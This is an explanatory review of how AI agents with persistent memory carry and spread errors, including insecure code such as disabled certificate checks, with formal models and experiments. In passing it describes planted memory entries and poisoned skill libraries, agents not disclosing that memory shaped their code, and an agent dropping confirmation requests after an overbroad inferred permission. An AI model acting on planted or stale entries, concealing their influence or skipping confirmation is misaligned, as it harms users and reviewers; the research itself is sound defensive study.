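# How AI agents with memory repeat and spread their errors: insecure code, wrong actions and the checks that help

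## What coding agents store and how a stored error comes back

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a real codebase. Unlike a chat assistant, which replies with text and leaves the user to copy over any code, a coding agent can read files, run commands and make changes on its own while the user watches, redirects it or walks away. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, makes this distinction. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agents do the same sort of work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when a user types "fix the failing tests", Claude Code runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The language model chooses each step. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools and assembles the text given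 to the model.

Coding agents start each session without the conversation history of earlier ones. Their makers have given them memory so that they don't have to rediscover details such as the build command each time. An agent's memory store is everything it keeps outside the model's weights and can use in a later task. An entry is one item in that store, such as a note, a rule, a preference or a record of past work.

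A good memory entry saves the developer from repeating a correction. But the agent can apply a bad entry just as easily, and in code the result may be a security hole that looks like a deliberate choice. The evidence conflicts on whether one bad entry typically does more damage than one ordinary mistake.

### One entry, from debugging session to production code

When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's TLS certificate to confirm that it has reached the intended server and not an impostor. Developers sometimes turn this check off while debugging, because test servers often use self-signed certificates, which no recognised authority vouches for and which the check would reject. In Python, they can do this with a single argument, `verify=False`. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, found real code of this kind on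 GitHub and described what could happen if a model with memory stored it as a preference.

Suppose a developer tells her agent to skip certificate checks on a test server while she hunts a bug. The agent writes an entry such as "prefers `verify=False` for HTTP requests", which the harness keeps after the session ends. The entry doesn't mention the bug or the test server. Three weeks later, she asks for a client that talks to a payment provider. Retrieval, which selects stored entries to show the model for the current task, returns the preference because the new task also involves HTTP requests. The agent follows it and writes the production client with the check off. Ordinary tests pass because any connection that succeeds with the check also succeeds without it. The session leaves a record, from which the agent may draw a new lesson, such as that service clients in this codebase disable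 certificate verification.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for text that combined preference wording, a disabled certificate check and a mention of debugging or testing, and got about 24,300 results. The count does little more than make the scenario plausible, and they don't treat it as an estimate of prevalence because such results include duplicates and irrelevant matches.

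Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the cycle down exactly. Their agent can have two stores. One, $M_k$, holds trajectories: a trajectory is the record of the actions an agent took in one task and what it observed, and the store keeps it together with the task and the outcome. The other, $S_k$, holds abstractions, the rules, summaries and skills that the agent infers from trajectories. When task $\tau_k$ arrives, the agent retrieves a context $C_k$, acts, and so produces a new trajectory $e_k$ with outcome $y_k$:

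$$C_k = R(\tau_k,\; M_k \cup S_k,\; B), \qquad e_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_k, C_k)$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval procedure, $B$ caps how much it may return, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its weights $\theta$ fixed. Afterwards the agent updates both stores:

$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(\tau_k, e_k, y_k)\}, \qquad S_{k+1} = \mathcal{U}_k(S_k, \mathcal{A}_k;\, M_{k+1})$$

$\mathcal{A}_k$ stands for the newly written abstractions, and $\mathcal{U}_k$ for the procedure that appends, merges, filters or prunes them. Since $\theta$ never changes, anything the agent carries from one task to the next is stored in $M$ or $S$, and retrieval draws on both. If the developer finds the certificate preference in $S$ and deletes it, the sessions it influenced are still in $M$.

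With coding agents, the code itself can also carry errors into later sessions, and the equations leave this out. The payment client is now in the repository, where any later session can read it as an example of how the team writes clients, even without a memory feature.

### The kinds of entry

The makers' documentation describes several kinds of stored item, and they differ most in who gets to see them before the agent uses them.

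| Kind | Who writes it | When the agent loads it | Who normally reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project memory file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | Developers, often with the agent drafting | At the start of every session | Colleagues, if the file is under version control |
| The agent's own notes | The agent, during a session or in the background afterwards | An index at the start and details on demand (Claude Code); in later sessions (Codex) | Nobody by default; the user can open the files |
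| Stored user preferences | The agent, from what the user states or implies | In that user's later sessions, across repositories | The user, at a permission prompt or in the settings |
| Trajectories | The harness, automatically | When the user resumes a session, or when a memory system retrieves or summarises old ones | Usually nobody |
| Abstractions | The agent, or a separate model, from trajectories | With the notes, or when a task matches (skills) | Nobody by default, unless they end up in a project memory file |

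The rows overlap. A note the agent writes about a past session is usually an abstraction too, and Claude Code keeps user preferences among its notes.

A project memory file is a text file of guidance in a repository that a coding agent loads when it starts work. Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The model receives the combined text as context but is not guaranteed to follow it. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads AGENTS.md files once per run, starting with a global file in the user's home directory and then the project's files from the root downwards. By default, it stops adding files when their total size reaches 32 KiB.

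People are meant to write these files, but agents also write parts of them. Claude Code has a command that generates a first version from the codebase, and OpenAI's *Customization* advises developers to have the agent update AGENTS.md whenever they correct the agent, so that later sessions inherit the fix. A change to a shared file normally goes through a pull request, where a colleague can read it before it takes effect. In *Coding Agents Do Not Need Personal Memory*, an opinion post without data, softwareguru bases an argument against the newer kinds of memory on this review step. "A bad line in AGENTS.md compounds", but a reviewer has a chance to catch it, whereas the same mistake in an automatically extracted store would affect later sessions unseen. Review doesn't cover global files in a home directory or private local files, because they never reach a pull request.

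Claude Code saves its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default in local sessions. Anthropic lists four types of notes: the user's role and working preferences, feedback (corrections the user gives and approaches the user confirms), project matters such as deadlines and decisions, and pointers to outside information. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index file, whichever comes first, and the model opens the longer topic files when it needs them. The interface shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories", and the user can browse, edit or delete the files at any time but doesn't have to review them. The notes stay until the user or Claude changes them, while Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period, so a note can remain after the only record of why the agent wrote it is gone.

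OpenAI's *Memories* says that Codex's memory feature is off by default and that, once a user enables it, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while before turning it into local files in the background. OpenAI calls these files generated state, which users can inspect but should not rely on editing by hand as their main means of control, and it tells teams to keep mandatory rules in AGENTS.md. The same page lists the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland as excluded at launch, but OpenAI has since extended the feature there, according to Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension*.

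GitHub's Copilot Memory separates preferences from facts. In the certificate example, the type of entry the agent stores affects both who receives it and how it is checked. A preference belongs to one user and can follow that user across all repositories and Copilot agents, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). A repository fact reaches every user of Copilot Memory on that repository. When Copilot asks permission to store an entry, it now states which type the entry will be, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Facts carry citations to the code that supports them, and Copilot checks those citations against the current branch before using the facts. For preferences, GitHub states only that Copilot uses "its best judgment" to confirm that they still apply.

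If Copilot stored `verify=False` as a preference, the entry would apply in all of the developer's projects, and Copilot would not check it against code. If Copilot stored it as a fact, it would check whether the code still supports the entry, but not whether the code is safe, so the entry would pass as long as the debugging line was still in the branch. GitHub also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, but the timer may reset whenever Copilot validates and uses one, so a bad entry in regular use could stay indefinitely.

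Microsoft's editor VS Code has a comparable user memory, and its first 200 lines load in every session, whatever the project. For notes about a repository, Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* recommends verifying the note against the code, moving it into a project file, putting the change through normal review, and then updating or removing the local copy.

People pay the least attention to trajectories. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a plain file so that users can rewind or resume a session. Research agents often also retrieve old trajectories as worked examples for similar tasks. Wang and colleagues caution that these records preserve what happened, but the agent's actions or explanations may have been wrong. Abstractions require more judgement, because whoever condenses a long session into a rule has to decide which details mattered and where else the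 rule applies. Some abstractions are skills, which are folders of instructions for a repeatable procedure. Codex first loads only a skill's name and description, then loads the full text when it chooses the skill for a task. People write skills too, and those are ordinary documentation rather than something the agent inferred.

### Where bad entries come from

Some entries are accidental errors, wrong from the moment the agent wrote them. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) treats the memory update as one step in the agent's loop, computed from the existing memory, the latest action and the latest observation. If the agent misreads a test result, the update therefore uses a faulty input, and nothing in that step marks it as faulty. Copilot can also pick up facts from pull requests that were closed without merging, and GitHub relies on the citation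 check to keep those facts from having any effect.

Other entries are rules that the agent generalised too far. The instruction to skip certificate checks was reasonable for one test server on one afternoon, but the agent stored it without those conditions. Wang and colleagues note that a rule that succeeds in one task may depend on conditions absent from another. Errors of this kind are probably the hardest to spot by reading the entry, because the developer will recognise something she did say.

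A stale entry was correct when someone wrote it but no longer is. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a useful memory that records a convention for naming log files and a particular logging library. If the team switches libraries, the same entry becomes a wrong instruction. Claude Code records when it last wrote a note, which helps identify stale entries. It also offers an audit of instruction files that looks for references to files or commands that do not exist. Neither feature would help with the certificate preference, which could be a day old and refer to a valid argument.

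Finally, an attacker can deliberately add an entry to memory, called a planted entry. The attacker only needs the agent to read the text at a moment when it might store it. Chen and colleagues assume no attacker in their study, but they note that ChatGPT can store an instruction beginning "Please remember that" even from a code comment, which a stranger could have written. The makers of coding agents have partly guarded against this. Claude Code asks for approval before it loads files from outside the project that a shared memory file refers to, and Codex has a setting that keeps sessions with web searches or external tool calls out of memory generation. Researchers have tested such attacks.

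The wording of an entry often doesn't show where it came from. For example, "Prefers `verify=False`" could have come from a hurried developer or an intruder.

### What amplification would mean

Amplification means that one stored error causes more errors, or errors that are harder to notice, than if the agent had made it once and forgotten it. An agent without memory can also write `verify=False` repeatedly because its model tends to, so a count of repeated errors can show amplification only when compared with a count from the same agent running without the entry. Amplification may also be limited because the agent may not retrieve the entry, the model may ignore it, or a user may delete it. Wang and colleagues say that their account does not imply that amplification is inevitable.

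The simplest way for a stored error to come back is for the same agent to reuse it across tasks. The agent retrieves the wrong entry, follows it, and does the same in later tasks, which is called error propagation. When agents share memory, the error can also reach other agents. In GitHub's logging example, the code review agent discovers a logging convention, the coding agent applies it in a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log file while debugging. A wrong convention could spread the same way.

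The agent can also regenerate the error in a new entry, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. An abstraction shapes the agent's work, and that work becomes the material for a new abstraction. The old error can reappear there even if the agent did not see the original abstraction when it wrote the new one. They write this chain as $s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$, where $H$ is the set of records the agent reads when it writes the new abstraction. Deleting the parent does not change the trajectories it influenced or remove the abstractions already drawn from them, so a thorough clean-up would have to find those as well. Whether the error returns depends on which records the agent retrieves, what it infers from them, and which new abstractions it stores.

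Concealment makes existing errors last longer but adds none by itself. A reviewer will compare the payment client with neighbouring code, and if the agent wrote that code under the same preference, a disabled certificate check will look like normal practice in the repository. The agent is unlikely to point out the cause, since Chen and colleagues found that the models they examined rarely disclosed that a stored memory had shaped their code. An automated reviewer may also be misled. Copilot's code review uses repository facts to spot inconsistent patterns in a pull request. If one of those facts was that clients in this repository skip certificate verification, it could flag a client that verifies certificates properly.

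## Theoretical accounts: when a stored error spreads and when it dies out

An error comes back in a new abstraction and stays in memory only if the agent learns from work it did under the old error, draws a wrong lesson from that work, and keeps the lesson. Wang and colleagues assign a probability to each step. Their account covers one round of this process, so it can't show whether errors grow over many rounds. Other models address that question, but they rely on stronger assumptions.

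### One round of error reproduction

The account describes a single synthesis, in which the agent reads some of its records and writes a new abstraction from them. Wang and colleagues flag an abstraction as bad if the agent's success rate on evaluation tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the abstraction than when it didn't. They don't label abstractions that the agent retrieved fewer than three times. The flag is a rough proxy for error, because a sound abstraction will look harmful if the agent mostly retrieves it on hard tasks.

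Each trajectory also comes with a list of the stored abstractions that the agent had in its context at the time. This allows three definitions:

- $q$ is the chance that the records the agent reads include at least one that it produced with a flagged abstraction in context.
- $\alpha$ is the chance that the new abstraction also earns a flag, given that exposure.
- $\eta$ is the chance that the agent stores the new abstraction, given that both of these things happened.

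Write $C$ for the exposure, $A$ for the flagged output and $W$ for storage. The definition of conditional probability then gives

$$\Pr(A \cap C) = \Pr(C)\,\Pr(A \mid C) = q\alpha, \qquad \Pr(A \cap C \cap W) = q\alpha\eta.$$

The steps don't need to be independent. Suppose that 40% of syntheses draw on exposed records, 30% of those produce a flagged abstraction, and the agent stores half of these abstractions. Then $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.06$, so in about six of every hundred syntheses the agent would store a flagged abstraction with a flagged one in its history.

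The total number of flagged abstractions entering memory could be higher, because an agent can also draw a wrong lesson from clean material. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example from customer support. One note records that a user reported defective headphones, and another that the user asked about a refund after returning an item. A faulty summary says the user wants to keep the headphones and receive a replacement. Both parent notes were correct, so $q\alpha\eta$ would not count this error.

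An example in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) is more like the errors that $\alpha$ is meant to capture. An agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the task's rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the prohibited payment again. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that write a diagnosis after each failure. They store false diagnoses, act on them, and reinforce them in later diagnoses, even when evidence from the task contradicts them.

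Wang and colleagues say that $\alpha$ is neither a causal effect nor a growth factor. It is not a causal effect because $q$ measures exposure, and the agent may have ignored the flagged abstraction it had in view. If $\alpha = 0.3$ but the agent would also write flagged abstractions 30% of the time from clean records, the old error contributed nothing. If the rate from clean records were 10%, and the exposure caused the whole difference, old errors would account for $0.4 \times (0.3 - 0.1) \times 0.5 = 0.04$ of syntheses rather than 0.06.

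Wang and colleagues compared these rates in logs from six combinations of model and benchmark. In most of them, abstractions with a flagged parent were flagged more often than those without one, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But they don't have the group sizes. They also didn't control for task difficulty, so the gap could come from error reproduction or from a run of hard tasks.

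The product of the three probabilities describes one synthesis with the memory store in a fixed state, so it isn't a growth factor. A newly stored error might raise $q$ for the next synthesis, or maintenance might remove it first. If the agent refused to learn from exposed records, $q$ would be zero, and if it rejected every flagged abstraction, none would enter the store. Wang and colleagues' design, which beat the other memory designs in most of their tests, discards every abstraction after one use. They therefore claim only that errors can reproduce when all three probabilities are positive, not that amplification is inevitable.

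### Why deleting the original entry may not be enough

In the certificate example, deleting the preference would leave behind the sessions it influenced and any rule the agent had drawn from them. Let $D$ be the stored entries that descend from the preference. If a clean-up deletes a set of entries $R$ from the abstraction store $S$ and does nothing else, Wang and colleagues' deletion remark reads

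$$S^{+} = S^{-} \setminus R, \qquad D^{+} = D^{-} \setminus R, \qquad M^{+} = M^{-},$$

where the minus and plus signs mark the stores before and after. If $R$ holds only the preference, $D$ and $M$ don't change. The remark is true by definition. In practice, the developer can only find the descendants reliably if the system recorded which entries were in context when it wrote each trajectory. The damage need not be permanent. Descendants can be deleted as well, and an old trajectory does no harm if the agent never retrieves it.

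How much deletion helps may depend on the kind of entry. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates two ways a false memory can last through a conversation. It can stay in the store, or it can change later questions, which then keep the error going. With two small models, false preferences lasted mainly because they stayed in the store, while false plans changed the later conversation much more. If coding agents behave similarly, deleting the certificate preference early would remove most of the problem, but deleting a wrong migration plan after the agent has started on it would not.

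### A simple model of spreading

To see what could happen over many rounds, one can count copies in the way epidemiologists count infections. The model here is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A wrong entry comes up in 10 tasks, the agent follows it in 60% of them, and in half of those cases it stores the error again as a new entry. The average number of new copies is

$$R = 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 3.$$

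If each copy produces as many copies as the original did, the next generation has 9 copies and the one after that has 27. An admission check that stops 90% of the copies lowers $R$ to 0.3, and all later generations together then contain fewer than half a copy on average ($0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + \dots \approx 0.43$). Any check that stops more than two thirds of the copies is enough, because it brings $R$ below 1 and the line eventually dies out.

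An error can also die out by chance. If each of the 10 retrievals independently has a 30% chance of leaving a copy, an error leaves 3 copies on average, but about 3% of errors die out without any check.

A stored error can do harm even if it doesn't spread. An admission check stops the agent from saving new copies of an entry, but not from using the original. With the check in place, the agent still follows the original entry in six of the ten tasks, and each of those may ship a client with certificate verification off. Whether the entry amplifies errors depends on how many of the ten tasks would have gone wrong without it. If only one would have, the entry has caused about five extra errors without being copied.

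Two published models have a similar threshold. *EVOMAL* (2026) treats the spread of planted text through a coding agent's skill library as a branching process, in which each infected skill produces a random number of infected descendants. The model assumes that copying rates stay the same from round to round and that the agent's own copies spread as readily as the attacker's originals. The experiment ran for five rounds, which can be too few to show whether a line of infected skills will die out or fill the library.

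In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error passing between agents grows when $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$ is above 1, where $\beta$ is how readily an agent adopts an error, $\delta$ is how readily it drops one, and $\rho(A)$ measures how densely the agents are connected. If each of five agents hears from the other four, $\rho(A)$ is 4, so an error would spread even if the agents dropped it three times as readily as they adopted it.

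The simple model's biggest omission is that copies compete for retrieval. Suppose the developer has ten tasks a month that involve HTTP requests. The agent already retrieves the original entry in all ten, so it will retrieve the three copies in those same tasks. If it still follows the error 60% of the time, the store gains three wrong entries every month, instead of the monthly gain tripling. The harness also caps how much it loads, and correct entries on the same subject may take some of the slots.

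Competition can also make things worse, because copies may displace the correct entries and an agent that sees the same claim five times may be more likely to accept it. The 60% would then not stay fixed. The model also leaves out systems that merge near-duplicates, users who correct the agent, and insecure code in the repository, which the agent can copy without retrieving any entry.

### What happens when entries compete

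Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured how a model responds when it reads true and false records together. They invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, and filled a store with ten records. In the main condition, nine of the ten gave a figure with one digit wrong. At each step, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. Each run lasted 150 steps. Nothing was deleted, and nobody attacked the store after the start.

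Their central quantity is the copy function $\gamma(\varphi)$, the chance that the agent states the falsehood when a share $\varphi$ of the retrieved records state it. If $f$ is the false share of a store with $n$ records, and $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the copy chance averaged over what retrieval might return, then on average

$$\dot f = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}.$$

The share of false entries in the store rises when the agent repeats the falsehood at a rate above that share, and falls when the rate is below it. The share changes more slowly as the store fills up.

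The average predicted individual runs poorly. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and the other eight in between. By the formula, four of the five models should have moved towards true records, yet each of the four ended with mostly false records in at least two thirds of its runs. A small early difference could change the outcome. In two runs of the same model, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. One agent happened to answer correctly and finished with a store that was 7% false, while the other repeated the falsehood and finished with one that was 99% false.

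This fits the simple model, in which luck matters, and it suggests that an early correction helps more than a late one. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20% when 15 verified records were added early, 40% when the same 15 were added late, and 47% when none were added. Each percentage comes from 15 runs, but the ordering held in a much larger repeat.

I would be wary of carrying the percentages over to coding agents.

 

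The agents could not look up an invented figure, whereas a coding agent can often open the relevant file. They also retrieved records at random, while coding agents mostly retrieve by relevance. When Chen, Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points in one condition.

*RoMeRL* (2026) models an agent that can overwrite entries in a store with a fixed number of slots. If each update corrects a wrong slot with probability at least $\lambda$, the error lasts at most $1/\lambda$ updates on average, or five updates if $\lambda$ is 20%. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that an update spoils a correct slot. In the long run, the share of wrong slots $p$ satisfies $p \le (1-\lambda)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, which gives $p \le \varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\lambda)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\lambda$ still at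 20%, at most a fifth of the slots would be wrong. Both bounds depend on $\lambda$, and the correction rate might be close to zero for an entry like the certificate preference, which breaks no test.

These loops resemble model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models produce less varied output and lose rare cases. Model collapse damages the weights, while an agent's weights stay fixed and a developer can read a bad memory entry and delete it. Chance also plays a much larger role in agent memory, because an agent reads a few records at a time while training averages over a whole corpus. Results about model collapse are a reason to look for feedback in agent memory, but they are not enough to predict how strong it will be.

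### Does a more capable agent make it worse?

One argument is that competence amplifies stored errors. A capable agent follows its stored entries more faithfully, including the wrong ones, and it works faster, so it completes more tasks before anyone notices. *Repository Memory Makes AI More Useful — and More Dangerous* (Lebedev, 2026), an opinion essay without data, argues that such an agent's mistakes are also harder to spot. An assistant that knows nothing about a repository tends to make mistakes with the wrong names or structure, which reviewers question. Once an agent has learned the local conventions, it writes the same mistake in the team's style, so reviewers approve it, and a temporary workaround gradually becomes the convention.

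However, a capable agent can also check an entry against the code and reject it. In the simple model, an agent that handles 20 tasks and follows the entry in 90% of them leaves $20 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 9$ copies on average. If it catches the error more often and follows the entry in only 5% of tasks, it leaves half a copy. So speed matters much less than whether the agent rejects bad entries.

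In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) kept a plausible but wrong piece of advice in view of five web-browsing agents throughout each task. Stronger and weaker agents followed it at the first step at similar rates, between 63% and 72%. On the tasks where they complied, the success rate of the agent with the highest baseline fell by 25.5 percentage points, while the weakest agent's fell by 2.1, which is within the noise. The stronger agents lost more because they started with higher success rates, and all five succeeded on only 17% to 31% of tasks after complying.

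This result supports part of the competence argument. Stronger agents lost more performance when the entry was in memory, compared with the same agents without it, but they didn't end up failing more often than the weak ones. None of the five was a leading model, and none was writing code.

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) found that the same memory helped mid-capability coding agents but made the strongest ones worse. The memory came from solved tasks, so the loss may come from distraction rather than copied errors. The team also ran most models only once.

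Other results support the counter-argument. In *EA-Graph* (2026), agents had to judge whether earlier checks on ported code still held after the original changed. Agents running Claude Sonnet repeatedly worked out the earlier state from the code and compared against it, without needing a structured memory. Agents running the smaller Haiku could have done the same, but only one of 14 comparable sessions scored well that way. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap on multiple-choice questions. Within a subject, false memory entries changed up to 34% of one small model's answers, but less than 1% of GPT-5.4-Mini's.

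An agent that can check its memory may still not act on what it finds. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents followed outdated instruction files over the code even while recognising the conflict. The paper attributes this to training, which it says teaches models to treat everything in such a file as an instruction, including sentences like "We use print for progress messages", which only describe the code and may be out of date. Agents may also miss the conflict. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models commonly failed to notice that a later observation had made a memory invalid.

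A stored error also does less harm when the agent has something to check it against. *MemDoctor* (2026) corrupted entries in an agent's memory of a dialogue and found that failures rose by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. A model's own knowledge can help in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested real facts instead of invented figures. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% of the time for those they had learned best.

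Some entries are not claims about code, so they can't be checked against it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent that is told "go ahead, no need to check with me" during one task and stores this as a general rule not to ask for confirmation. Even if the note says the permission was for that task only, the agent may infer the general rule when it reads the note later. Better reasoning does not obviously protect against this, since agents are useful partly because they infer what a user would want from a few remarks.

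A researcher could decide between the two arguments by running agents of different ability on the same tasks, with and without the same wrong entry. If the entry adds more errors in stronger agents, and reviewers miss more of those errors, the results would support the competence argument. They would support the counter-argument if stronger agents more often open the relevant code and drop the entry. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) uses part of this design, with 22 maintenance tasks and two models, and counts how often the agent acts on file paths that no longer exist.

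A dead path is an easy case because the agent gets an error as soon as it tries to open the file. The certificate preference produces no error, so an agent would have to recall that the setting is dangerous in production and be willing to overrule something the developer appears to have asked for. An experiment that used only dead paths could therefore make capable agents look safer than they are.

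## Experiments with agents that learn from their own past runs

Whether a stored error spreads depends on how often an agent follows wrong entries and saves the results. Theory can't predict these rates, but researchers have measured some of them by letting agents work through hundreds or thousands of tasks while their memory grows. In several experiments, agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored less, though agents with a flawed memory often still did better than agents with none. Few of the tasks involved software, and most of the models are small or at least a generation old.

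### Storing every run

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents that stored records of their own past attempts and retrieved them as worked examples for similar tasks. The first agent wrote code to try to answer 2,392 questions from clinicians about hospital records. The second predicted a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 cases, and it succeeded if the average distance between its path and the correct one was within a set limit. The third sorted 1,200 cases of network traffic from connected devices into 34 categories, most of them types of attack. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

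Each agent started with 100 or 180 records built from training data, and the researchers compared four rules for adding to them. The first, the fixed rule, adds nothing, and the second stores every run. The third stores a run if a language model rates it good enough, and the fourth stores a run only if its output matches the known correct answer. The researchers call this human evaluation, but they simulated the human with the answer key, so the results show what a reviewer who never made mistakes could achieve.

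| Rule for storing | Health records: accuracy (records at end) | Driving: success rate (records at end) | Network intrusion: accuracy (records at end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| LLM filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Ground-truth filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

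Storing everything scored worst with all three agents. With the intrusion agent, though, all four scores are within about three points of each other, and with 1,200 cases, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

With the LLM filter, the health-record agent stored a run whenever the model itself signaled that the task was finished. It stored about 1,780 new runs but solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half of the stored runs must have been wrong. Accuracy was still almost twice as high as with the fixed memory. The correct runs probably helped because they resembled the new tasks more closely than the 100 starting records did.

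When the same agent stored everything, it did worse than with the fixed memory, and by the same calculation more than 85% of its new records were wrong. A memory can evidently contain many errors and still be useful, but these runs don't show how many is too many, because a worse agent also produces more wrong records.

The driving agent ended up with almost the same number of records under the LLM filter and the ground-truth filter, but the success rates were 14 percentage points apart, so the difference came from which runs it stored, not how many. With the LLM filter, it even did worse than with its 180 starting records. The LLM judge had lenient instructions to accept small sideways or forward movements as long as the general direction was right.

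Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving runs with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and found the same steady improvement under the ground-truth filter. They didn't test storing everything with these models, so the runs don't show whether a larger model also gets worse when its memory fills with its own mistakes.

### Whether agents copy the errors they retrieve

Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that agents imitate what they retrieve. For each task, they measured how closely it resembled the retrieved task and how closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, using a plagiarism detector to compare code. The two measures rose together, a pattern they call experience-following. An agent that finds a close match in memory tends to repeat the old solution, whether or not it was right.

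This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks often have similar correct solutions, so even an agent that ignored its memory would produce similar outputs.

In the error-free comparison runs, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same records for each task but replaced its stored paths with the correct ones, so any difference in success comes from errors in the stored paths. The agent did worse with its own records from the start. The gap widened over the run when it stored everything or used the LLM filter. With the ground-truth filter the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent was doing slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

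Amplification could explain the widening gap, but so could a simpler change in what the agent retrieves. Early in the run, it mostly retrieves the clean records it started with. As the store fills up, it retrieves more of its own work. This shift would widen the gap even if no old error ever led to a new one.

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the driving agent's 180 starting paths and ran 500 tasks. Performance dropped quickly. The agent's memory did not change during the test, so the drop came entirely from error propagation.

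*MemDoctor* tested how errors spread, with tighter controls, in an assistant that remembers long conversations containing text and images. In one example, a stored record labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for the frangipani photos, the assistant finds the record, cites it and returns the wrong picture.

The researchers planted one known error at a time and replayed the rest of the conversation. Replaying a conversation can change later outputs even if no fact has changed, so they also ran a control in which they only reordered the sentences of the same record. They then counted the extra failures among the questions $Q_0$ that the assistant had answered correctly before any edit:

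$$P_{\text{excess}} = \frac{1}{|Q_0|}\sum_{q \in Q_0}\left[c(\hat a_q^{\,\text{control}}) - c(\hat a_q^{\,\text{error}})\right]$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 133 distortions, a plausible wrong value replaced the right one. The assistant then answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% after the control edit. This 43-point increase is an average over the two cases described earlier, with an increase of 68 points when there was no other evidence and 10 points when there was. Leaving the fact out of the record raised the error rate less, by 25 points.

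The assistant quoted the corrupted record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, so these answers looked well supported. Even without any repair, later updates to the memory removed about a fifth of the distortions before the conversation ended.

The model was also poor at finding these errors. When it reviewed its own answers without being told that they were wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the distortion cases, because the answer matched the record. A repair procedure that checks each answer against the stored evidence, and can rewrite a record from the original conversation, did somewhat better on ordinary questions. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%.

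The 43 points probably overstate the harm of a typical wrong record, because the researchers kept a planted distortion only if the edited record, read alone, led the model to the wrong value. When they traced 394 of the assistant's ordinary failures, 34% began with retrieval, 18% with a badly written record and 10% with a bad update. The experiment also tested multimodal dialogue rather than coding. A coding agent can often check a stored claim against the code, so many of its errors are closer to the 10-point case, but the certificate preference is an exception.

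### Keeping the records but discarding the lessons

The records in these experiments described particular events. Many agents also store general lessons, and Wang and colleagues tested whether storing them makes errors worse. They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on a separate set of 60 to 134 tasks.

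Researchers compared agents that stored trajectories, abstractions or both with their own design, Anti-Persistence, which stores every trajectory but no abstractions. When a new task arrives, the agent can write a lesson from similar past runs, use it once and throw it away.

The agent has four ways of using its past runs. It can read the records as they are, extract a pattern of actions from successful runs, write a plan from successful runs, or write warnings from failed ones. It gives each method $\mu$ a score for the current task $\tau$ and picks the highest:

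$$U(\mu \mid \tau) = \hat r(\mu \mid \tau) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\max(n_\mu, 1)}}$$

The first term is the average reward the method earned on similar tasks, where a success counts as 1 and writing a lesson subtracts a small penalty. $N$ is the number of similar past attempts the agent looks up, and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the method, so the second term is larger for methods the agent has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term.

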